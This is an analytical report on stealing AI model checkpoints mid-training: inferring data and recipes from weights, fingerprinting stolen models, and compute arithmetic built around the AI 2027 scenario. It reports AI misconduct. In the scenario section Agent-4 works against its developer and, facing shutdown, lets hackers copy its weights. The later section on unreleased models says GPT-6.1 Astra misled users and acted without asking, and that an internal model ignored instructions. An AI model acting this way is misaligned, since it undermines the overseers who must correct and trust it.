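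The tokenizer gives a rough hint about the data. Developers usually build one by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The saved list of joins therefore ranks the pairs by how common they were. If fragments of Python code or Korean words come early in the list, the sample contained a lot of Python or Korean. But the developer fixes the tokenizer before the training run starts, sometimes years before, and may have borrowed it from another company. Even a recent tokenizer reflects only its sample, not how the developer filtered the pretraining text or in what order the model read it.

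### Guessing the data from the change in the weights

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, studied a narrower problem and made more progress. They assume that someone has a model both before and after fine-tuning and knows which optimizer the developer used and for how many steps, but has none of the fine-tuning data. Their method looks for public documents that would have had the same effect on the model, rather than trying to reconstruct the original data.

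Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the direction in which training moved the model. Each candidate document would also move the original model in some direction, which its gradient shows. The method searches for the set of documents with the highest score:

score = (sum of the moves the documents would cause) · (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers weight by weight and adding up the products, so the score is high when the lists point the same way. The program adds one document at a time, choosing each for what it contributes to the total. Taking the documents with the best individual scores works badly because many of them are near-duplicates.

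The researchers did not have the true labels, so they used the fine-tuned model to label the documents, for example by news topic. A document's gradient also changes as a model learns, so they built artificial intermediate checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights, then looked for documents that matched on average across all of them.

They tested the method by choosing 1,000 documents, retraining the original model on them and comparing the result with a model trained on the true data.

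| Task | Random documents | Selected documents | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 2 classes (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO web documents, 3B model (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO web documents, 1B model (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

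On AG News the selected documents closed nearly two thirds of the gap between random and true data, and on IMDB they closed a third. The results on web documents look stronger, though on the 1B model simply picking the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as the full method (2.63 against 2.61). On the 3B model the full method did clearly better (2.30 against 2.76). The selected web documents resembled the true ones no more than random documents did, by the researchers' own measures of shared vocabulary and meaning. So the method finds a useful substitute for the data, but one that can look quite different from the original.

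All of this concerns fine-tuning on a tiny scale. Morris and colleagues trained on 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens each, which is under 640,000 tokens. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining used about nine million times as many. Pretraining also starts from random weights, which a thief wouldn't have unless he had stolen the first checkpoint, and the direction of an early step is a poor guide to where the model will be a million steps later. The weights are also too small to contain the full pretraining text. Olmo 3 7B's weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits, while its pretraining text comes to roughly 24 TB at four characters per token. Even compressed to a quarter of its size, the text would be over 400 times as large as the weights.

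Mid-training is a more plausible target. It is short, and the choice of data mix made a large difference to Olmo 3's mathematics scores, so knowing the right mix is valuable. A thief with copies from before and after mid-training would have the two models the method needs. But he would already have the model the mix produced, so he would need the data only to train a different one, such as the next base model he stole or built. The method would help him finish a stolen model only if he had two copies from the same unfinished stage. Also, Ai2 used 100 billion tokens in mid-training, about 150,000 times more than Morris and colleagues dealt with, and some of a frontier developer's mix may have no public counterpart to find.

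### What a series of copies adds

Morris and colleagues had to invent their intermediate checkpoints. A thief who copied a whole directory might have real ones, and Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how well saved checkpoints can stand in for the full history of a run. They define the influence of a training example as how much closer it brings the weights to their final values, in squared distance:

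influence = 2 × (update · (final weights − current weights)) − (size of update)²

If a model has a single weight that is now 0 and will end at 10, an update of +1 cuts the squared distance to the final weight from 100 to 81. Its influence is therefore 19, which matches the formula (2 × 1 × 10 − 1). An update away from 10 has negative influence.

Calculating this exactly requires the weights at every step. Nishida and colleagues estimated it from checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart and compared the estimates with exact values on a Pythia model of 70 million parameters. The correlation was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. This is probably because weights change more slowly late in a run, so each checkpoint is a good approximation of the model at every step until the next one. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced,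 the end of the run is therefore the easiest part to analyse. Developers also often choose their data most carefully for that part, as Marin did for its cooldowns.

These researchers already had the training data and measured the influence of known examples, so their work doesn't show that anyone could recover unknown ones. A thief could try the same calculation on public documents from many subjects, to see which ones would have pushed the model towards the later checkpoints at each stage. But if a subject had more influence late in training, that doesn't show the developers used more of it then, because the model may only by then have been ready to learn it. In 18 Pythia runs, literature was more influential early on and science and technology later, although the developers had shuffled the data and never changed the mix.

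### Rows that training never touched

Small details of early checkpoints can show how a developer set up a run. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) wanted copies of Pythia-160M that differed from the original only in their random starting weights, or only in the order of their data. The public PolyPythias models were labeled as offering both, but the researchers checked the released files and found that the labels were wrong.

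Tang and colleagues tested for data order using the matrix that turns tokens into numbers, which has one row per token. In Pythia, a row changes noticeably only once its token has occurred in the training text. The first batch contains about two million tokens, so after a few steps only some rare tokens still have untouched rows. Which ones depends on the order of the data, and two runs that use the same text in the same order leave the same rows untouched. To compare two models' sets of untouched tokens, they divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. They checked the method against the real Pythia training data and found it accurate with one exception, where the changes may have been too small for the number format to record.

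The models labelled as having different starting weights actually shared both their starting weights and their data order with the original. They had their own random weights at step 0, but the original model's weights had replaced them by step 1. The optimizer had apparently kept the gradient it calculated from the discarded weights, and that gradient visibly affected the next update. An outsider with only the files could find this mistake, which the developers had not documented.

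The rows for padding tokens, which never occur in the text, lasted much longer. After 143,000 steps, each still pointed in almost exactly the direction it had at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 (1 means the same direction). Weight decay had only shortened it.

That shrinkage also reveals the learning rate, although Tang and colleagues did not use it this way. Under the usual form of weight decay, each step multiplies a row that gets no gradient by one minus the product of the learning rate and a decay setting. If the setting were 0.1 and the learning rate averaged 0.0001, the row would shrink to about 37% of its length in 100,000 steps. Someone with two dated copies who could guess the decay setting could calculate the average learning rate between them, and a series of copies would reveal most of the schedule. This method fails for models that use one matrix for both input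 and output, because every row gets a gradient.

### How much know-how the weights hold

Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND. The report extends RAND's 2024 work on protecting weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Most of this know-how is outside the weights, in code on researchers' machines, in documents and chat channels, and in people's heads, so RAND considers it harder to protect than weights.

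RAND also compares stealing a model with stealing a training method. A stolen model is useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if he has the compute, data and engineers to use it. RAND's example is RL from human feedback. Stealing it early would not have given a thief a model to deploy, but it would have given him a lasting advantage in making his own models usable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

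In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee thinks weights show the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could get the secrets in them by asking the model. Grok 4.5, which was accidentally trained on a snapshot of Cursor's code, may be a mild example. Banerjee adds that someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

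For a single finished model, Banerjee is mostly right. The header gives the architecture, but the rest of the recipe leaves marks that are faint or hard to interpret. A thief could not learn from the files how Cursor scored its coding tasks or why Ai2 rejected its first four mid-training mixes. RAND's "some" is compatible with that. Banerjee and RAND would disagree mainly about a thief who takes many models, a case neither discusses in detail.

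### Experimental models as a record of methods

A research snapshot can reveal more about methods than a checkpoint of the main run, because researchers make these models to compare methods. In a typical experiment, they train two models that differ in one respect. A thief with both could test them and learn which choice worked better without paying for the training. If the models differed in architecture, the thief could also see what the difference was. If they differed in training data, the thief would learn only that one mix worked better than the other, unless he had another source of information about what the mixes were.

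File names often reveal how a model was trained. The name of an outsider's continuation of Marin's 8B model includes its learning rate, and Marin's own file names indicate which models went through a cooldown. Researchers name files this way so they can find them again, but the names also help anyone else who gets into the directory.

Failed experiments are also useful to a thief. When RAND's researchers sorted comments from the experts they consulted, they listed knowing what does not work as part of what makes an insight valuable. Marin's staff tried two wrong remedies for the rising loss in the 8B run before they found z-loss. A thief with checkpoints from the failed attempts could have seen that resetting the optimizer state made no difference. By comparing the broken runs, where the output layer's weights grew from checkpoint to checkpoint, with the repaired one, where they stayed under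 control, the thief could also have learned where the problem was, but not how the team had changed the loss.

Merged models are the one case in which someone can recover a recipe almost exactly from the files. Ai2 averaged two mid-trained versions of Olmo 3 32B, and Marin's Snowball went through several merges. A merged model's weights are nearly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so someone who has the parents can solve for the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir used samples of the weights to recover the proportions of one published merge to within 0.011. Further fine-tuning after the merge makes the result less clear. Their score for evidence of merging is close to 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned, while an unmerged model can score 0.25 by chance.

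These inferences require the thief to have the parent models, failed models and rejected variants, which a developer does not release. Customers' hosting companies may hold the final model, but it contains none of these. Old experimental models are therefore worth protecting even when they are too weak for anyone to want to run.

### The Pangu dispute

The same traces can help expose a thief, since a developer might find its own model inside someone else's. The best-known public attempt to prove that one model was derived from another involved two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it by turning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model, into a mixture of experts and training it further. Anyone could download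 Qwen2.5-14B, so the argument was about honesty and credit rather than theft.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues at HonestAGI, compares models by how widely the numbers in their attention weights spread. Attention has four weight matrices in each layer. The group calculated the standard deviation of each matrix in every layer, which gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to a common average and spread, then calculated how closely those of two models matched, with 1 meaning an identical shape. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four matrices, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

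They also tested models known to be derived from others. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same curves as the original. Qwen1.5-MoE, which its developers built from a smaller dense model, remained very similar to that model.

The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than a score of 0.927 makes it look. Pairs within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9, so the gap between Pangu and an ordinary close relative is small. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so each curve has far fewer independent values than points, and two unrelated models whose curves both rise with depth can match well. Yoon and colleagues also argue that the fingerprint survives very long training because Pangu kept it through a claimed 13 trillion tokens, but this assumes that Pangu inherited the fingerprint, which is what they set out to prove.

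Huawei denied the claim the next day. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's released code, according to TMTPost (2025). Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code according to the relevant standards, as reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Copying code files is common in open-source work and doesn't show that anyone copied weights.

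Nobody has settled the question. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder reported that an archived copy survived. Whistle-blowers then made their own claims, which the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post covered in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*. DIGITIMES describes anonymous internal posts alleging that Huawei's staff had continued training rivals' models, and reports that the lab director's later resignation revived the controversy. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built their tool partly because of this case, write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute.

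### Whether an owner could recognise a stolen copy

A developer that suspected a theft would be better placed than HonestAGI because it would also have its own checkpoints and training records. If it could obtain the suspect model's weights, comparing them directly with its own would probably be enough. Models trained from separate random starting weights end up with almost unrelated weights, so even a weak similarity is strong evidence of a shared origin. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. If a thief's further training reduced the similarity to 0.1, it would still be about 30 times that of the unrelated pair. They also tested their tool on 15 published models with documented origins. It identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among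 the candidates, and flagged none of the 107 wrong candidates.

Those tests don't show how much similarity survives trillions of further tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a fingerprint from the random starting weights persists through training and through continued training on other data, but the initial training covered only about 10 billion tokens. The result is therefore encouraging for an owner whose thief had a small budget, and less informative if the thief was a government that doubled the length of the training run.

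A thief might also disguise the weights. Kim's experiments showed that rescaling pairs of matrices can leave a model's answers unchanged, and other rearrangements have the same property. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested their score against such disguises on GPT-2 models. The score did not change, while simpler comparisons of the weights weakened or failed. The score also separated true descendants from models that had only learned to imitate the original's answers, but it works only when the two models have compatible architectures. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers once thought robust. They set their thresholds high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed theft.

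Similarity also doesn't show which model was copied from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that most similarity scores stay the same when the two models are swapped, so it uses a third model from the same family to work out which came first. A developer with a long series of saved checkpoints would have many such models.

The owner's position is weaker if the owner can only send questions to the suspect model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities of a model's first word of output and can often identify the model behind a service. But Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, looked closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because heavy post-training had overwritten the signs of its origin. Models trained on similar text can also give similar answers without sharing an ancestor. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models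 on 250 inputs, treats its results as hypotheses for closer study.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a more specific test, which uses training records to check whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the examples in the owner's training run. The test works because every example influences the final model, but later examples partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones. The same records might also show when a checkpoint was stolen. The stolen copy should show the strongest traces of text it was trained on shortly before the theft, and none of text used later in the owner's run. Further training by the thief would weaken these traces, and nobody seems to have tried the test on an unfinished model.

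Banerjee suggests training a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, so that the owner can test a suspect service by typing the phrase in. To identify stolen checkpoints, developers would have to plant the phrase early, because one added in post-training would be missing from every copy saved during pretraining. Planting a different phrase at each stage would also narrow down when the theft happened. Further training can erase these responses, so the owner would have to test how long each one lasted.

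All of these tests need either the thief's copy of the weights or answers from his model. A company that sold access to a stolen model would have to give its customers those answers, but a state that used the model only inside its own agencies would leave the owner with nothing to test.

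## AI 2027's scenario of stealing a model still in training

The best-known account of a state stealing a model for its own use is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. In February 2027 of the scenario, China copies the leading American model while its developer, OpenBrain, is still training it. OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional companies. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. They and their three co-authors drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they call the scenario their best guess.

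### A model that never finishes training

In January 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2 almost continuously, using reinforcement learning on games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day OpenBrain replaces the weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced. There is no final checkpoint to wait for, so a thief only has to decide when to steal the weights.

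Earlier in the scenario, China's leaders had to decide when to steal OpenBrain's weights. In mid-2026 their intelligence agencies think they can copy the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Taking the earlier model, Agent-1, would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. The leaders decide to wait, which would get them a better model unless OpenBrain's defences improved first.

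Agent-2 is more valuable than Agent-1 because it does more of the research. AI 2027 measures this with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) that a company makes in one week with its AI's help. Agent-1's multiplier starts at 1.5 and later reaches 2, while Agent-2's reaches 3. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, so tripling algorithmic progress roughly doubles the total.

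OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because further training still improves it so much that the company sees no reason to release a product. China can't buy access to Agent-2 as it could if the model were released, and Chinese spies have already reported what it can do.

The theft also saves DeepCent months of training, by a rough estimate from the scenario's numbers. A reply in the online comments on *AI 2027*, apparently by one of its authors, puts the early version of Agent-2 at 10^28 FLOP. DeepCent's main site has the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the whole site would need nearly five months to train an equivalent model, even with methods as good as OpenBrain's. In the story, DeepCent has the stolen model running within weeks.

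### How the thief falls behind again

In AI 2027, the stolen copy of Agent-2 is out of date almost immediately. In March 2027, a month after the theft, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which reasons in strings of numbers instead of text and learns more efficiently from difficult tasks. Agent-3 has an AI R&D progress multiplier of 4 in March and 10 in June. By August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, while DeepCent, which has deployed and post-trained the stolen Agent-2, has a multiplier of 10.

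In AI 2027, DeepCent's lag shrinks from about six months before the theft to two months in August, but the gap grows when measured in ordinary algorithmic progress. This is because the leader is progressing much faster by August. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 is 9 to 12 months of ordinary progress, while two months at 10 to 25 is 20 to 50 months.

*AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to compute. OpenBrain has about twice as much at the time of the theft and still does in August. DeepCent also has to train on older chips of several kinds, which are harder to connect and program. A second theft would be difficult because Agent-3 is a much bigger file and OpenBrain has closed most of the fast connections out of its data centres, so DeepCent will have to train its own models from then on.

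In the scenario, know-how is much less of a problem for the thief, because Chinese spies have been collecting OpenBrain's methods all along and the stolen model does much of the engineering needed to run itself on Chinese chips. Cursor's experience with Composer 2 suggests that setting up RL is harder than the scenario makes it seem. But the scenario implies that Agent-2 can build what DeepCent lacks because it is almost as good as the best human research engineers. A thief who stole a weaker model would get much less help.

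The authors' accounts differ on some details. In the story, OpenBrain detects the theft the same morning, but Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement by one of the five authors, expects the American government to find out within a month. Scott Alexander, another author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that China "maintains near-parity" after the theft, which fits the two-month gap better than it fits the difference in multipliers.

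The two-month gap also matters later in the scenario, when OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that a still newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company and want to stop using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A theft can therefore do damage even if the thief never catches up, because it makes the developer less willing to slow down.

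### Later revisions and criticism

AI 2027's dates have changed several times. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its forecasters' most likely single year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030. A July 2025 update moved the forecast median back by a year and a half, and a December update replaced a graph whose curve had been generated incorrectly.

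In 2026 the forecasts of the group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, moved earlier again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by a forecasting company that had been more cautious from the start, shows the group's forecasts moving towards the company's during 2025 and then back.

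The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 22 months between the scenario's publication and its fictional theft would take 24 to 31 months, which puts the equivalent point between about April and November 2027.

The same update also makes the group's forecasting model account for the training a developer has to do before a better method improves its AI. This change matters more for the value of a stolen copy because it makes very fast progress less likely. In the original story, new ideas turn into better models so quickly that OpenBrain surpasses the stolen copy within weeks. If each improvement needs a new training run, the copy would stay useful for longer.

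AI 2027 also assumes that one company is far ahead. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a variant by Steven Veld, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. China again steals Agent-2 and fine-tunes it, this time naming the result Deep-1. Later, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down and lets Chinese hackers copy its weights, and nobody notices. The American government then orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, but DeepCent keeps the improvements it gained from the copy, and China takes the lead. China does better in this version because it steals twice and the second copy is nearly up to date.

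Most people in the field seem to find the theft itself plausible. In an anonymous poll that Dean ran at AI security workshops, security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, and the poll doesn't show whether they expected the thief to take a finished model or one still in training.

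### What a stolen checkpoint saves

A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and doesn't come from *AI 2027*, shows how the compute a thief saves depends on the assumptions. Let C be the compute the developer plans to use for a model, and f the share already used when the thief copies the checkpoint. The thief's methods are worse, so he needs r times as much compute as the developer to make the same progress.

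cost of starting afresh = r × C

cost of finishing the stolen checkpoint = r × (1 − f) × C

Suppose the developer needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train the whole model (C), the checkpoint is stolen 60% of the way through (f = 0.6), and the thief needs three times as much compute as the developer for the same training (r = 3). The thief would need 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to start from scratch, but only 6 × 10^26 to finish the stolen checkpoint. The theft therefore saves 9 × 10^26 FLOP, three times what the developer used to produce the checkpoint. The thief still needs more compute to finish the model than the developer would have used to train all of it.

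The table converts this into time, assuming that the thief and the developer each have 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed and that both continue training from the day of the theft.

| Share of compute spent at the theft | Compute the thief still needs | Thief finishes after | Developer finishes after | Thief's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no theft, both start now) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 434 days | 145 days | 289 days |
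| 25% | 1.1 × 10^27 | 326 days | 109 days | 217 days |
| 60% | 6 × 10^26 | 174 days | 58 days | 116 days |
| 90% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 43 days | 14 days | 29 days |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In the 60% row, the thief finishes about four months after the developer and spends over $800 million, at $2 per chip-hour. At about the same time, anyone could download an open-weight model of similar quality for free. With these numbers, finishing a stolen model is worthwhile only if the thief has a copy from later in training, more chips or better methods than in the example.

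### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the stolen run continues smoothly. If it doesn't, the thief has some room for error, because finishing the run takes 40% as much compute as starting afresh. He could go through the remaining training two and a half times before using as much compute as a fresh start. With a copy from 25% of the way through, he could do so only 1.3 times, so a complete failure followed by a second full attempt would take more compute than training from scratch.

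Most failures would set a thief back less than that, since the runs described earlier recovered quickly from a lost optimizer state and even from a change of architecture. However, Marin had to repeat the last phase of its 32B run, which used about a sixth as many tokens as the finished model's whole training. A thief who had to repeat a sixth of the run in the example would need another 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and another 72 days. He would still use less compute than if he had started from scratch, but he would now have his model about two months later than someone who waited for an open-weight model.

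A thief who couldn't continue the training would have only the stolen checkpoint. There is no public example of an outsider continuing to train a frontier model from a mid-training checkpoint, so the chance of success is hard to estimate. Cursor and Mistral both started from finished models.

The value of r depends on how far the thief's methods lag behind the developer's. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the rate RAND reports for 2012 to 2023, a thief with an r of 3 is about 13 months behind. A thief four months behind would have an r of about 1.4. Finishing the checkpoint would take that thief 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 7.1 × 10^26 to train from scratch, and would end only about 24 days after the developer finished. Both thieves save the same percentage of compute, f, but the one with better methods gets the model while it is still ahead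 of the free alternatives.

A single value of r is also too simple. The stolen files reveal the architecture, so the thief may waste less compute on the rest of pretraining than he would on a model of his own. In RL he may waste more, because the checkpoint doesn't include the developer's tasks and scoring programs.

It is also easy to overestimate f, because the total compute it is measured against includes the RL still to come. By Cursor's figure, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2, so a copy stolen at the end of pretraining would have an f of about 0.25. In the example, a thief with that copy would finish seven months after the developer.

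The thief could instead skip the rest of the planned run and go straight to the short final phase described earlier, which is a tenth as long as the planned run. This would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and 43 days, so he would have a base model before the developer had finished its own. On the simplified loss curve used earlier for Olmo 3, the part of the loss that training can still remove would be about 11% higher than after the full run. The model would still be good enough for many purposes.

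A model like the fictional Agent-2 never finishes training, so C and f are undefined. The thief has no run to complete and can only try to keep up with the developer, which takes r times the developer's monthly compute. Even with perfect methods (an r of 1), a thief with half the developer's chips would make half as much progress from training, which is roughly what happens to DeepCent.

### Who would want an unfinished model

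The strongest reason to steal an unreleased model is that it might speed up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally and that makes its research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could get the same speed-up and might overtake everyone. He thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth stealing, especially as the victim would tighten security afterwards.

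Some evidence suggests that developers already rely on their internal models in this way. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of its compute devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures how much the company uses its models, but not how much they speed up its research.

Speeding up research takes a lot of chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run the copies of Agent-3 that do research and another 25% for their experiments. A thief with a small cluster could run a few copies but couldn't test most of their ideas. Similarly, Russian spies in the scenario regularly steal American methods, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no large AI project of its own.

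Misuse is different because it takes very little hardware. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of memory, which is about eleven H100s. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, points out that running a model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, whereas training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million. He agrees that it matters for competition between countries that a stolen model goes out of date. But he is most concerned about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and for that it doesn't matter that the developer has a better one a few months later.

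This is a good argument, but the four-month lag of open-weight models weakens it. If open models reach the same dangerous ability four months later, the theft only brings the danger forward by four months. The theft would matter much more if open developers removed the ability from their models before release, or if defenders needed those four months to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. According to Transformer, one of the models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a pre-release OpenAI model without guardrails. A criminal group with a copy of such a model could have done real harm in four months.

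Nevo also thinks that stealing a model might advance an attacker by years. That estimate seems too high for anyone who can download the best open models, as nearly everyone can. It would be right if the leading open developers, most of them Chinese, stopped publishing their weights.

Selling the model is less promising. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering it to the public, since the developer has more chips and lower costs. He thinks another government might pay $100 million or more, but notes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would want it, and that the price is lower because open models are only slightly behind.

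In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) gives two reasons why security would still matter if China caught up. First, rivals at the same level have more reason to sabotage each other's training, and a company sabotaged just as AI began to automate research might never recover. Second, other countries with strong hacking abilities would still want the models. The first is a good reason to protect a training cluster, but it adds little to the value of a stolen checkpoint, because sabotage does not require copying anything.

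Whether an unfinished model is worth stealing depends mostly on whether the thief can train it. A thief who can only run the model is limited to the abilities it had when it was stolen. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would probably be less useful to him than a good open-weight model, which already answers questions and follows instructions, so he would want a copy from the last weeks of post-training. A state with 100,000 chips could use a checkpoint from either stage, and it may prefer one from late in pretraining if it plans to do its own RL for purposes the developer would never have trained for, such as military planning.

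### Why developers keep models they don't release

Developers' behaviour suggests that unreleased models are valuable. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at completing complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done or continued a task without asking them first, even when that meant using outside tools in unsafe ways.

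OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future versions of GPT-6. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company will keep refining that model while it investigates what went wrong.

A thief who copied that base model would start where OpenAI's next training run starts. Both would skip pretraining, but by the calculation above, the thief's saving would be r times larger. The thief would lack OpenAI's RL tasks but could also ignore its safety standards.

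The cancelled version would be less useful to steal, because the faults that stopped its release would also affect the thief. A research assistant that lies about its results is a problem for anyone who relies on it. A thief who wanted the model for hacking, however, might care less that it ignores the limits its users set.

An earlier case shows that staff can depend on an unreleased model. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew an internal model in 2026 after the model ignored instructions and published its benchmark results online. The company improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that a "well loved system" had been taken down "at expense to internal acceleration".

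The investigation into GPT-6.1 Astra also gives OpenAI a reason to keep more than the base model. To find out when the model began to mislead users, researchers would probably need to compare checkpoints from several stages of its post-training, including versions that OpenAI has decided never to release.

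## How saving and sharing checkpoints multiplies the copies

An investigation like OpenAI's into GPT-6.1 Astra might need a few dozen old checkpoints, but a large training run can save thousands, mainly to recover from frequent chip failures. Staff then copy some of them to other machines for testing, further training and reinforcement learning (RL). The developer has to protect every copy because a thief needs only one good one.

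### How often a run stops

The best-known figures on how often training stops come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for maintenance or changes of settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to do significant work on only three occasions.

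Smaller runs stop less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster that used 480 chips to train Solar Open, a mixture of experts with 102 billion parameters, in the second half of 2025. Lablup makes software for managing such clusters. The run broke off about every 56 hours, or once per 27,000 chip-hours, compared with at most once per 50,000 for Meta's run. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites a much higher rate of 100 to 230 critical failures a week on a cluster of about 10,000 chips, but that figure covers the whole cluster, not a single job.

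Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google used to lose ten minutes or more per failure while it waited for healthy machines. In this run, training continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed, and each interruption lasted only tens of seconds.

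Frequent failures are a reason to save often. Lablup uses a standard formula that balances the time spent saving against the work that a failure destroys:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

For most of the Solar Open run, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came 56 hours apart on average, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. With Meta's failure rate and a 30-second save, it would be about 14 minutes, or just over 100 saves a day. The formula assumes that failures happen at random, which doesn't quite fit Lablup's data because operators sometimes stopped the run on purpose just after a save. In practice, the Solar Open team saved every two and a quarter hours during the main phase, and 523 times in 55 days.

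### From the chips to shared storage

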